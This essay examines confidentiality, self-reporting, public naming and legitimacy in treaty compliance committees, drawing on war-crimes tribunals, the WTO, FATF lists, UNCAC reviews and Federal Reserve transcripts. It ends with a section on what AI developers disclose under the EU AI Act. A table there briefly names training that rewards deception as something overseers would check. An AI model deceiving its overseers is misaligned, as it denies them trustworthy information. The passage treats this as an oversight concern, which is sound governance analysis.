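| Private inspection by a judge | Gets an impartial reader, but may have no chance to comment | Shows the document to one person and gets most of it back | Has to trust the judge |
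| Adverse inference | May lose the point if it refuses to produce evidence | Keeps the document but pays for it if it is the accused | Can read why the refusal counted |
| Summary, with less weight for undisclosed evidence | Can answer the substance of the charge | Protects its source but may have a weaker case | Can judge the reasoning if the court publishes the summary |
| Security-cleared advocate | Gets a lawyer who can test the evidence but cannot discuss it freely | Has to trust one more reader | Sees no more of the evidence |

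In Blaškić, the tribunal could issue binding orders and report a refusal to the Security Council, which had made cooperation compulsory for every state. A facilitative committee, which advises and helps states, usually cannot force them to produce evidence, so it could only invite them to use the Blaškić procedure. One member could read a document under the same conditions, but if the state declined, the committee could only record the refusal. A government might prefer this offer to an open-ended request because it would know in advance who would read the document and that nobody would keep a copy.

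A committee can draw an adverse inference without the power to impose a penalty, but it needs the authority to make findings. The Appellate Body could also rely on its holding that WTO members must answer a panel's requests. If a treaty contains no such duty, the state can reply that it was free to refuse. The committee could still report that it could not confirm compliance, much as the IAEA states when it can vouch only for the nuclear material that a state declared.

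Committees could most easily borrow the rule from Kadi's case about evidence that the accuser withholds. Only a court can annul a sanction, but any committee can refuse to rely on an accusation it cannot test. If one state uses intelligence to accuse another, the committee can ask for a summary specific enough for the accused state to answer, and set the accusation aside if the accuser refuses. Security-cleared advocates would be harder to arrange, because the state holding the secret would probably insist on vetting them itself.

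## Confidential self-reporting and public naming

Judges can draw conclusions from a state's refusal to produce a document only if they know to ask for it. Many breaches stay hidden unless the government responsible admits them or someone else discovers them. Some compliance committees try to encourage admissions by keeping them confidential, while others rely on the threat of public naming. The choice depends partly on why states break treaties.

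### Weakness or calculation

The managerial school of international relations holds that few governments break treaties on purpose. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, attribute most apparent breaches to unclear treaty language, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time social and economic changes take. They attribute missing reports to low priority or weak bureaucracy. If they are right, punishment will achieve little. They recommend better ways to settle disputes over what treaties mean, technical and financial help, and transparency.

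They argue that governments mostly enforce treaties by "jawboning", which means asking a state to justify itself, in public and in private, until it runs out of excuses. They do not argue for secrecy. Their main example is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only along a country's edge, facing outward, but this one stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government claimed that it tracked spacecraft. The United States pressed the matter for years and linked it to future arms agreements, and the Soviet government finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Refusing would have put those agreements at risk, so persuasion was not the only pressure.

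Treves and colleagues extended the managerial argument to defend confidentiality in environmental committees. They argued that a government that has failed to comply through weakness may not ask for help if rivals or journalists will find out too.

Supporters of public pressure think governments are more calculating than this. Exposure can damage a government's reputation, give its domestic opponents evidence and drive away investors. In 1989 Japan could legally have opted out of a new international ban on the ivory trade. As Chayes and Chayes recount, it accepted the ban after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and other governments threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. The head of Japan's environment agency wanted "to avoid isolation in the international community". Reputation evidently mattered, though the threat of sanctions makes it hard to know how much.

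Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, and they treat a willingness to comply as a useful assumption. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs writes that the managerial school treats formal enforcement as almost irrelevant. The school's critics reply that high compliance may simply mean that governments sign treaties that require little of them.

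### When a government would report itself

A simple model shows when confidentiality should make a difference. Suppose a government knows that it has broken a treaty. Admitting the breach would cost it *A*, in embarrassment and extra scrutiny. If it stays silent, there is a chance *p* that someone will detect the breach, which would then cost it *C*. The government reports itself if

A < p × C.

Suppose that being caught costs 10, a closed admission costs 2 and an open admission costs 5. All these numbers are invented.

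| Chance of detection | Expected cost of silence | Closed admission, cost 2 | Open admission, cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | No | No |
| 0.3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

Admitting a violation confidentially becomes worthwhile for a government when the chance of detection exceeds 0.2, and admitting it publicly becomes worthwhile when the chance exceeds 0.5. Confidentiality therefore changes the government's decision only between those two values. Below 0.2, the government won't confess even in complete confidence, so the committee needs better monitoring. Above 0.5, the government would confess even if the committee made the admission public.

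Confidential self-reporting also depends on some threat of exposure. If the committee also keeps breaches that others uncover private, the government's loss from being caught might fall from 10 to 4. With a 0.3 chance of detection, its expected loss from staying silent would then be only 1.2, and it would not admit the breach even in private. Confidentiality and public naming can therefore support each other if the committee keeps admissions private and names governments that hide a breach.

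Leaks weaken the incentive to confess. If there is a chance *q* that a closed admission becomes public, its expected cost is

2 × (1 − q) + 5 × q = 2 + 3q.

If the chance of detection is 0.3, the government stops reporting once it thinks the chance of a leak is above one in three. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reports on Iran have leaked often, so a government would be right to ask about leaks before reporting its own noncompliance.

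### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is aid. If a state loses 5 from an open admission but receives aid worth 3, its net loss is 2, the same as from a closed admission without aid. Aid could therefore explain some of the self-reports to the ozone committee just as well as privacy does.

The model also assumes that the government knows about the breach, but it may not know if a private company is responsible, as with the illegal production of CFC-11. It also treats the government as one decision-maker, although an environment ministry might welcome an admission that brings it a bigger budget while the foreign ministry tries to block the admission.

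Easy admissions might also encourage breaches. At a detection chance of 0.3, a government that plans to stay silent expects to lose 3 from a breach. If it would lose only 2 by confessing privately, a breach that gains it 2.5 becomes worthwhile. The committee would then learn about more breaches partly because more occurred. It could limit this effect by requiring the government to repair the damage, or by offering confidentiality only for a first breach.

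The chance of detection varies greatly between treaties. Dai, a political scientist, points out that regimes get their information in very different ways and that the nuclear non-proliferation regime sends its own inspectors. A committee that mainly reads national reports depends more on outsiders to find what governments omit. Publishing the reports may help outsiders do so, which would raise *p*, but it also makes admissions more damaging to governments.

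Publicity may also strengthen domestic opposition to compliance. Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, describes a model by Stephen Chaudoin in which an international institution announces that a government is breaking the rules. The announcement can mobilise people who would gain from compliance, but those who profit from the breach may fight harder to protect it. For example, a ruling against a tariff might make the protected industry lobby more. If the industry wins, being caught hurts the government less than the committee expected.

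### What followed human rights naming

The best-known test of public naming, Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008), examined human rights in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted press releases and reports by Amnesty International, articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at each country's record in the following year, using one scale for political rights and another for "terror", which covered killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. She accounted for each country's earlier record, wealth, population, wars and form of government.

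Terror rarely fell after a country was publicly named, and it sometimes rose. Torture and disappearances were both more common after several kinds of organisation had criticised a country. The increase in torture was small. A country that all three kinds of organisation had criticised scored about 0.14 points higher the next year, on a scale from 0 to 2, than a similar country that none had criticised.

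For political rights, such as fair elections, the main estimates suggested improvement but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The improvement was clearer after three years. Hafner-Burton suggests that a government can pass an election law more easily than it can control every police officer. Some leaders may also hold an election to satisfy foreign critics and beat up the opposition to ensure they win. She cites Zimbabwe in 2008, where the government's supporters beat and tortured the opposition leader and persecuted his followers until he withdrew.

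These results do not prove that naming caused more torture, because organisations may criticise a country when a crisis there is already getting worse. Their choice of targets also depended on more than the severity of abuse. Eleven countries had the worst terror score in 2000, but only three of them were among Amnesty's ten main targets, a list that also included the United Kingdom and the United States. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for how organisations choose targets by using factors that should influence naming but not repression, such as the size of a country's armed forces. In the analysis of terror, these factors predicted naming only weakly, and she advises particular caution about that result. A large army might also make repression easier, which would undermine the method.

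Later writers have not found a simple rule for when shaming works. Snyder (2019) describes the evidence as mixed and dependent on conditions, and warns against building a human rights strategy on shaming. The effect depends partly on who does the naming. According to an essay in Public Seminar, when the American senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, some people in China responded by proposing a "Snowden Street" for the American embassy in Beijing. In UN human rights reviews, governments are more likely to accept a recommendation from a friendly state than the same recommendation from another country, though they may not carry it out.

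Local groups may matter too. Schoner (2023) argues in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* that rulings on individual complaints in repressive countries may improve human rights when civil society organisations publicise them. Without publicity, a ruling would put little pressure on anybody.

This evidence applies only partly to an ordinary compliance committee. A dictator who stops torturing opponents may lose power, but a government that reports its refrigerant imports correctly risks much less. A treaty committee can also tell the government exactly which figure or law to change, while critics may condemn its conduct as a whole in a press release.

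### The financial lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) names states for more technical weaknesses. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries created it to set standards against money laundering, and it later added terrorist financing. Its standards are not legally binding. It initially preferred peer review to blacklists, but began naming jurisdictions in 2000 and has used its present process since 2010.

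FATF publishes a grey list of countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them under closer monitoring, and a black list of high-risk countries that have not done enough. A grey listing does not prohibit any transactions, but banks must examine risky customers more closely, and many use a customer's country as a sign of risk.

Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that banks enforce the standards by moving business away from listed countries. Using quarterly data on cross-border banking from 2010 to 2015, Morse found that a listed country's bank liabilities fell by about 14 percent. Listing also significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. In a talk about her later book, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws of this kind in 2009 and more than 100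 had them about six years later. In many listed countries, banks lobbied for stricter laws because they wanted their country taken off the list.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, dispute the financial part of this account. Missing data had reduced Morse's sample of 47 listed countries to ten. When they dropped the control variables but kept the same small sample, the effect hardly changed. When they then added the missing countries and 88 that had never been on a list, the estimated fall in bank liabilities shrank to less than 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no reliable fall in incoming portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

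Case-Ruchala and Nance explain this by looking at how banks make decisions. Banks consult many official lists, which often conflict, and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients from specialist companies, so FATF's judgment on a whole country may add little. They also point to field experiments in which banks offered services to fictitious clients whose descriptions should have aroused suspicion.

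More recent evidence also suggests that listing is costly. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found that grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly economic output. For a country with a quarterly output of $50 billion, that would mean losing $650 million to $1.3 billion in inflows. They compared flows around the listing with those expected from a large set of economic and financial conditions. They also looked for a sudden change when FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

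The disagreement probably comes partly from the data. Case-Ruchala and Nance looked for an average effect across many countries. Lagarda and Verastegui studied short periods around the decision and found the greatest losses in developing and emerging economies and in those most open to trade. They also cite Collin and colleagues (2016), who found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer international payments, with no consistent change in payments sent. A real cost for some countries therefore seems likely, though Morse's 14 percent looks too high as a general estimate.

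Even if the cost were small, the list could change policy, because a government acts on the cost it expects. One official compared the prospect of a listing to "a gun to the head". *C* in the reporting model is therefore the government's estimate of the cost. But Case-Ruchala and Nance suspect that many of the resulting reforms exist mainly on paper. Lagarda and Verastegui did not test whether grey-listing reduces money laundering, and a count of new laws cannot show whether it does.

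### Anti-corruption reviews

The 192 parties to the UN Convention against Corruption review one another. The state under review first fills in a self-assessment. Reviewers from other governments examine it, usually visit the country, and write a report. The UN publishes a summary but releases the full report only if the state agrees.

Some governments promise to go further by signing the voluntary *Transparency Pledge* of the UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups. The pledge sets minimum standards for openness and public participation in the reviews. The coalition listed 46 states as signatories in December 2025, about a quarter of the parties, but its report *UNCAC at a glance, three years later* (2025), published on 9 December, counted 42. The report rated four signatories as fully compliant (Chile, North Macedonia, Switzerland and the United States), 19 as mostly compliant,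 and Tunisia and Afghanistan as non-compliant. Several other states had not yet reached the stages that the pledge covers.

By then, 83 reviews in the second cycle were complete. States had published the full report in 49 of them (59 percent), which means many governments released it without having signed the pledge. Only 14 (17 percent) had published their self-assessment. Governments may be less willing to publish their own admissions than criticism by others, as the case for confidential reporting would suggest. They may also see the self-assessment as a working paper of little interest.

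Freedom of information laws sometimes override a government's decision to keep a document confidential. Campaigners sent requests in 46 countries from 2023 onwards and obtained 27 documents that had not been public. Fifteen governments did not answer. A Spanish court ruled that there was no reason to keep Spain's self-assessment confidential, but the government had not released it by December 2025. A treaty body therefore cannot guarantee that a document will stay confidential if national law gives citizens a right to it.

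Nobody has shown that being able to keep self-assessments private makes states more candid in them. A useful test would compare how many weaknesses governments admitted in assessments they expected to publish and in those they expected to withhold. The comparison would be imperfect, because governments with fewer weaknesses may be more willing to publish.

Confidentiality has not made the reviews quick either. The rules allow six months, but completed reviews took 5.3 years on average, and those of Bolivia and Honduras took nine. Secrecy, government delays or a shortage of staff could explain this, but when little is public, outsiders find it hard to tell which government is responsible for a delay.

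### Private warnings before public naming

A committee can start with a private warning and name the state only if that fails. FATF's process works roughly like this.

1. Experts examine a country's laws and visit it to see how well they work, about once every ten years.
2. The government receives a draft report and can dispute it. FATF's members then discuss the report and publish it.
3. If the country has too many failing ratings, it becomes eligible for listing, but it first has time to show improvement.
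4. If it improves too little, FATF puts it on the grey list and publishes the problems it must fix.
5. If it still falls short, FATF can move it to the black list and, in the worst cases, ask members to restrict business with it. When Morse described the process, FATF had in practice asked for such restrictions only against Iran and North Korea.

FATF publishes its evaluation before the warning period ends, so banks can anticipate a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found signs that banks react before it happens. A treaty committee could keep more of the early stage private by sending its questions only to the government and giving it perhaps 90 days to answer. In its early years, the ozone committee questioned states and publicly named them at the same time.

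A private stage lets the government correct errors before they do damage, which matters because public naming is hard to undo. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of their lost inflows after leaving the FATF grey list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A country listed by mistake would therefore not regain all its business, even after FATF corrected the error.

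In the reporting model, the private stage encourages admissions most when the committee has only a suspicion. Once the committee has strong evidence, the chance of detection is close to 1, and a government that would lose 10 if detected would rather admit openly and lose 5. At that point, privacy mainly helps to correct mistakes and agree on repairs.

The obvious danger is delay, because a government can answer each letter with a promise and friendly states may keep asking for one more chance. A fixed deadline and a published threshold make delay harder. Morse considers FATF's clear threshold one reason banks trust the list, since a country with enough failing ratings automatically becomes eligible for listing. Members still decide whether the country has improved enough to avoid being named, so some favouritism remains possible.

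Naming may also be too weak unless the state has something worse to fear. According to Morse, cross-border bank lending in the Philippines changed little after the first grey listing but fell sharply when FATF threatened a more serious listing. Turkey, a FATF member, reformed its law only after FATF threatened to suspend its membership. A treaty committee that can only name states has no such threat to make unless the other parties are willing to add one.

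## Whether openness makes a compliance body more legitimate

A committee that can threaten few penalties depends on governments, companies and the public accepting its conclusions. Supporters of open procedures argue that openness makes people more willing to accept a committee's rulings and makes the committee more worthy of acceptance. The evidence for these two claims differs.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A biased committee with good publicity could be legitimate only in the sociological sense. Bodansky (2007) complains in *The Concept of Legitimacy in International Law* that much of the writing on the subject fails to distinguish the two.

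Legitimacy matters most when a state disagrees with a ruling. A state that accepts the committee's authority has a reason to comply even with a ruling it considers mistaken.

### What outsiders can check

Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution mainly by whether it avoids serious injustice, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would, and follows its own procedures and goals. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these standards. During the 1990s, for example, the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons, according to research they cite. To detect similar favouritism in a compliance committee, an outsider would need to compare how it treated several states.

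Outsiders can more easily see whether an institution answers their questions, so Buchanan and Keohane treat persistent secrecy as evidence against the institution. They compare the outsider to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably suspect a fault if the seller won't let a mechanic examine the car.

Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of dishonesty for a weapons inspectorate than for a car seller, because even an honest inspectorate has good reasons to protect the secrets other people have given it. Its refusal proves little unless it also turns away a trustworthy examiner who would keep the contents of its files secret.

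Buchanan and Keohane also argue that publishing accurate information is not enough. For people to hold an institution to account, the information must meet four conditions:

- They can get it at a reasonable cost.
- Someone has put it together and explained it.
- It reaches the people who are supposed to hold the institution to account.
- Those people have a motive to use it.

A WTO hearing that can be watched only in Geneva is expensive to follow for people who live elsewhere. The Kyoto webcasts were much cheaper to follow, but a viewer who had never heard of an emissions registry would still have needed an explanation. Campaign groups, journalists and researchers often provide one. Officials know more than any outsider, but because knowledge is spread among many such groups, they cannot predict who will piece together an embarrassing story, which gives them a reason to behave well.

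Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to question who oversees an institution and by what standards. They also want the institution to justify its controversial decisions publicly and early enough for critics to respond. Better information for existing overseers is not enough for them. They point out that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A committee that shows its files only to other governments would not satisfy them.

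In his 1999 article *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky predicted that legitimacy would become a central problem for environmental law as decisions moved from national governments to international bodies. But according to Fitzmaurice, he considers transparency and public participation fairly weak sources of legitimacy, because they let people tell officials what they think without giving them a share in the decision. Fitzmaurice nevertheless considers both pivotal to compliance procedures.

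Part of this disagreement disappears if the parties' consent gives a committee its authority and openness only helps others see whether the committee uses that authority as the parties agreed. How much openness a committee needs then depends on its powers. In his later paper, Bodansky recommends looking at how much authority an institution has, what type it is, and which issues it covers. By that standard, the Kyoto branch, which can suspend a state from emissions trading, needs to explain itself more fully than a committee that only gives advice.

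### Governments, companies and the public

*Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance* argues that what an institution needs to be legitimate depends on which communities must accept its authority and on the prevailing norms in its field. A compliance committee usually has at least three such communities, which want different things.

Governments created the committee and can change its rules or stop cooperating. They want it to treat them as it treats their rivals, and they can often check this without publicity. Under the ozone treaty, for instance, other parties may ask for the papers behind a recommendation. A committee closed to the public can therefore be quite transparent to the treaty's parties.

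Companies usually have no vote and often no seat at the hearing, but they may supply the data. A manufacturer may trust a committee mainly because the committee has never leaked a production figure. But the manufacturer also has an interest in openness, because it will want to know whether the committee let a foreign competitor exceed the limit. The public has to rely on what the committee publishes or what somebody leaks.

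These communities can reach opposite conclusions about the same decision. The OPCW's agreement to call one former possessor of chemical weapons "a State Party" may have reassured that government, but it gives other readers a reason to wonder what else has been left out. At the WTO, the EU wanted an open appeal hearing, partly to promote public trust, but Brazil and India opposed it. Anyone who claims that openness increases legitimacy therefore has to specify whose acceptance they mean.

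### Posturing and working lunches

The main argument against openness is that people bargain differently in front of an audience. *Open-door or closed-door?*, a 2004 article by the political scientist David Stasavage, uses a mathematical model to compare public and private negotiations. It suggests that publicity encourages representatives to take overly aggressive positions, which makes negotiations more likely to break down.

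An invented example shows how this could affect a compliance case. An official is negotiating a recovery plan for her country. She can accept a compromise worth 5 to her government, or demand terms worth 8 with an even chance that the talks will collapse and leave it with nothing. The demand is worth 4 on average, so in private she accepts the compromise. If journalists are watching, a tough demand also earns her credit at home worth 2, whatever happens in the talks. Its expected value to her is now

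0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6,

so she makes it, and half of such talks fail.

The effect can occur without hostile voters. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, an earlier paper, models negotiators who want their superiors to think they are good at reading an opponent. The less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when their superiors can watch the whole process than when they see only the result.

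Negotiators can also move the real discussion elsewhere. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate EU laws, was almost entirely secret until the late 1990s. It made public access to documents the rule in 2001 and has streamed its legislative debates since 2009. *Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine, 2024) examined its meetings from 1990 to 2019 and found that as they opened up, ministers took many more informal breaks, especially for lunch, and often used them to discuss controversial subjects. Breaks were also more common when ministers had reason to worry about opposition to the EU at home.

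EU ministers' working lunches are well suited to private discussion. In an earlier draft, Kleine explains that each government normally sends only its minister, and a European commissioner and a senior Council official join them. Nobody takes minutes or circulates papers. Some lunches cover legislation on that day's agenda, although the EU's treaty requires ministers to deliberate on it in public.

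Twelve countries also joined between 2004 and 2007, nearly doubling the number of people at the meetings, so ministers might have wanted a smaller gathering even without cameras. Officials also had less reason to record ministers' lunch discussions separately when the meetings were secret, so some of the increase may come from better records. Still, the link with opposition at home is what one would expect if ministers were avoiding an audience.

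If compliance hearings had the same effect, governments might read out statements in public and settle recovery plans by telephone. The public could then learn less than it does from the minutes of a closed meeting.

Private bargaining also does harm, often to people outside the negotiations. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of trade flows in WTO disputes since 1995, accepts that governments are more likely to settle in private but argues that privacy also lets them make deals at other countries' expense. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that competing participants used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. When all communication was public, participants competed less and divided the gains more equally. A small state that suspects a committee of treating a large one leniently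 would have a similar concern, although the participants, unlike government negotiators, had no voters or ministries to answer to.

Openness can also improve the arguments governments make. *The trade off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision making* applies the theorist Jon Elster's idea of the "civilising force of hypocrisy" to the EU's Council. A government that wants an exemption to help a favoured company would be embarrassed to say so in public, so it has to drop the demand or find a reason that others could accept. Even if that reason is insincere, other governments can hold the government to it later.

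### When the US central bank published its transcripts

The best evidence on how publicity affects a committee's discussions comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. In 1993, most members learned that staff had kept transcripts of meetings they had thought were private. The committee then agreed to publish its transcripts with a delay of about five years. This let researchers compare how members spoke before and after they knew outsiders would read their words.

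The chair, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that members tried out new ideas at the meetings and often rejected them or changed their minds during the discussion. He warned that publicity might discourage this.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested his concern. In their model, members care about their professional reputations. If a member disagrees with the chair and turns out to be wrong, publication lets everyone see the mistake, so agreeing is safer. They then studied what members had said in the meetings and found that members became less likely to disagree with the chair after the change.

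Economists later used software to sort the members' remarks by topic. They compared new members with experienced ones, expecting new members to react more strongly to publicity because their reputations were less established. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, new members covered more subjects and cited more figures than before, which suggests that they prepared better. But when it discussed what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth.

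The economists then looked at how often other members later took up subjects a member had raised. By this measure, new members became more influential after 1993, and the economists concluded that better preparation probably outweighed the loss of debate. But influential members can still be wrong, and neither analysis shows that the committee set better interest rates because of the transcripts.

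The transcripts may also exaggerate the loss of disagreement. Experts who want to look united can argue in informal meetings beforehand, much like the EU ministers at their lunches. The published record would then show less disagreement even if the experts disagreed as much as before.

These results are difficult to apply to a treaty committee. Central bankers on a national committee share a subject and a country, and their careers depend partly on being right about the economy. A member of the ozone committee represents a government, which may want its delegate to defend an ally publicly. Publicity could make that member disagree more often, and for worse reasons. Independent members, such as those of the Aarhus committee, are more like the central bankers, but they may need a government's support for their next appointment. Fear of offending that government could affect them as much as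 fear of being wrong.

### Explaining a decision or showing the debate

A committee can explain its decision without letting anyone watch the members reach it. Kleine's draft describes this difference with terms from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. "Transparency in process" means information about how the members decided, and "transparency in rationale" means information about their reasons and the facts behind them.

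A 2014 Swedish study by Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues compared open meetings with closed meetings that were explained afterwards. Participants read short descriptions of representatives making decisions in schools, which varied in how much the representatives revealed. Participants were more willing to accept the procedure when it was transparent, and a careful explanation after a closed meeting was enough to increase acceptance. An open process increased acceptance more than such an explanation only when the representatives came close to an ideal of reasoned, respectful discussion.

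In an earlier experiment by de Fine Licht on how public health care sets priorities among patients, openness tended to reduce trust in health care, perhaps because it reminded people that somebody has to go without treatment. A compliance committee makes similarly uncomfortable choices when it gives one state more time than another.

Survey experiments on international organisations are broader in scope but provide less evidence about opening meetings. In a study published in 2019, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg surveyed people in four countries in different parts of the world, varying how they described the procedures and results of organisations dealing with the economy, security and climate change. Procedures and results both affected whether people considered an organisation legitimate. Fewer of the qualities tested mattered for climate organisations than for economic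 ones, so a finding about trade panels may not hold for an emissions committee.

All these experiments measure what people believe after reading a description. Most of the public will never read even that much about a compliance committee, while government lawyers will read the whole finding, and their government may have money at stake. If a good explanation makes people more willing to accept a decision from a closed meeting, as the Swedish result suggests, it may do so even when the decision was biased.

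Suppose a committee gives Arvenia, the imaginary solvent producer, six more months to comply because Arvenia's neighbours promised to support another member's candidate for chair. The committee's published explanation is that Arvenia's inspectorate lost half its staff, which is plausible, and people accept it. The committee has gained legitimacy in the sociological sense but lost it in the normative sense.

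Publication still limits what the committee can do in later cases. When a second state loses half its inspectors and asks for six months, it can quote Arvenia's case. The committee must then grant the request, explain the difference or look biased. This works only if the published reasons are specific. A phrase like "special national circumstances" would have let the committee treat the two states differently without explaining why.

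Opening the deliberation might not have exposed the bargain, because the members could have made it informally outside the meeting. Public deliberation would also make it harder for an honest member to admit that a state's defence had changed her mind. Combining a public hearing with private drafting and detailed published reasons therefore seems sensible, and the Aarhus and Kyoto committees already do this. The political scientist Daniel Naurin, whom Kleine cites, describes a similar division in which closed committees work out proposals and open plenaries debate and vote on them.

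### Can a closed committee earn trust?

Some committees also have to close the hearing because the whole case depends on secret information. They can still publish their reasons, but readers of a heavily redacted finding cannot check whether the facts support it, so the committee needs someone else to do some of the checking.

Independent members are a safeguard because a member who does not represent a government has less reason to protect one. Outsiders cannot observe independence directly, but they can look at who nominated a member, what other jobs she holds and whether she withdrew from cases involving her own country. A committee should therefore publish this information even if it publishes little else. The fight over the European Commission's nominee to the Aarhus committee shows that governments take such details seriously. Independent members can still make mistakes, which outsiders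 will struggle to find in a closed case.

An audit of secrecy claims comes closest to the car buyer's mechanic. An auditor with full access, appointed by neither the committee nor the state concerned, would examine the withheld passages and publish how many deserved protection. The auditor need not read everything. Suppose a committee has made thousands of redactions, and one in ten is unjustified. If the auditor checks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad redaction is

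1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent.

If only one in fifty redactions is unjustified, the chance of finding one falls to about 33 percent, so finding none in a small sample would not prove much. The auditor should also examine the most important redactions in each case, because one hidden paragraph can matter more than a hundred hidden company names.

The WTO aircraft panel, investment tribunals and the judge in the Blaškić procedure could all review secrecy claims in the case before them. None of them regularly reports to the public on how often such claims were justified, so we can only guess how an audit of these claims would affect public trust. An audit would also have to address Buchanan and Keohane's concern about who oversees whom, since an auditor chosen by the largest contributors might reassure only those contributors.

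Later release is the substitute with the most direct evidence. The US central bankers changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years. Delayed publication can therefore still influence members, but it doesn't fully protect frank discussion. A longer delay would probably protect frankness better, since more members would have retired by the time anyone read their remarks, but it would also leave critics less time to correct a mistake.

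Britain's naval orders in the Corfu Channel case became public too late to affect the judgment. A treaty could set a release date for the files when the committee closes each case and require a published reason for any extension. Trade secrets often lose their value as products change, so many commercial files could probably be released within a few years. Weapon designs might have to stay secret indefinitely, and the public would have to depend on the auditor for those.

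Governments may accept a closed committee as legitimate because they can question its secretariat and replace its members. Published reasons may also satisfy many people, if the Swedish results apply to them. But Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires that outsiders be able to find out when their trust is misplaced. They favour a very strong presumption of transparency that good reasons can overcome. They argue that the public can discuss and correct the harm from too much openness, but cannot respond to actions it never hears about.

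## What AI developers and governments keep secret under present AI rules

Developers of the most advanced AI models hold almost every kind of secret that earlier compliance bodies had to protect. A single model can be a company's most valuable product, a tool for attacking computers and part of a classified military programme. The rules on who may see confidential information about these models come mainly from the European Union and a few American states. Some companies also voluntarily show such information to outside reviewers.

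### What an overseer might want to see

Disclosure can cause commercial harm if a competitor copies a technique, and security harm if it helps a thief or an enemy. It can also spread dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon.

| Information | What an overseer could learn | Main harm from release |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | What the model can do when outsiders test it | All three, because whoever holds the weights can run the model |
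| Training methods | Whether training rewarded deception or other dangerous behaviour | Commercial |
| Training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) | Whether the model exceeds a size limit | Commercial |
| Chip locations | Whether somebody could be training a large model in secret | Security, since the sites could become targets |
| Dangerous-capability test results | Whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Dangerous knowledge, if they include the model's answers |
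| Security measures | Whether the company could stop a thief from copying the weights | Security |
| Incident logs | What went wrong and whether the company described it honestly | Commercial and security |
| Military uses | Whether armed forces respect an agreed limit | Security |

The harm from disclosure often depends on how much detail it includes. A company can announce that its model passed a test of dangerous biological knowledge without helping anyone make a weapon, but publishing the model's answers might help an attacker. A model's weights are harder to disclose in part. An overseer can test the model on the company's own computers without taking a copy, but if the weights leak, nobody can reliably get every copy back.

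Harmless-looking figures can also reveal a secret in combination, as they could under the ozone treaty. Suppose a company reports that it used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, and a competitor knows that it ran 100,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the most they could have done is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds = 8.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A company might object to publishing both its training compute and its chip count because a competitor could use them to judge how efficient its training software is. In a hypothetical case, the competitor learns that the company used about 35 percent of its chips' capacity, which is a measure of that efficiency.

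### Full reports for the EU, summaries for the public

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, gives regulators access to company secrets and requires them to keep what they learn confidential. Article 78, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, covers the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, source code, classified information and national security interests, among other things.

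Authorities may request only data "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak, but an authority may then have nothing left to release when the secret has lost its value.

Access to source code is especially restricted. To see the code of an AI system that the Act classifies as high-risk, an authority must give reasons for its request and show that it needs the code to check compliance. According to Mishcon de Reya, the authority must also have exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient.

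Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours secrecy because companies can claim trade secrets with little proof, while regulators must meet a high threshold to disclose information. The worry about unproven claims is reasonable, since Article 78 sets out no procedure for testing them. But the critique applies "strictly necessary" to disclosure, whereas in Article 78 it limits what authorities may request.

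The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, sets more detailed rules for the most advanced models. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their obligations under the Act. The code gives the AI Office (part of the Commission) and the public different access.

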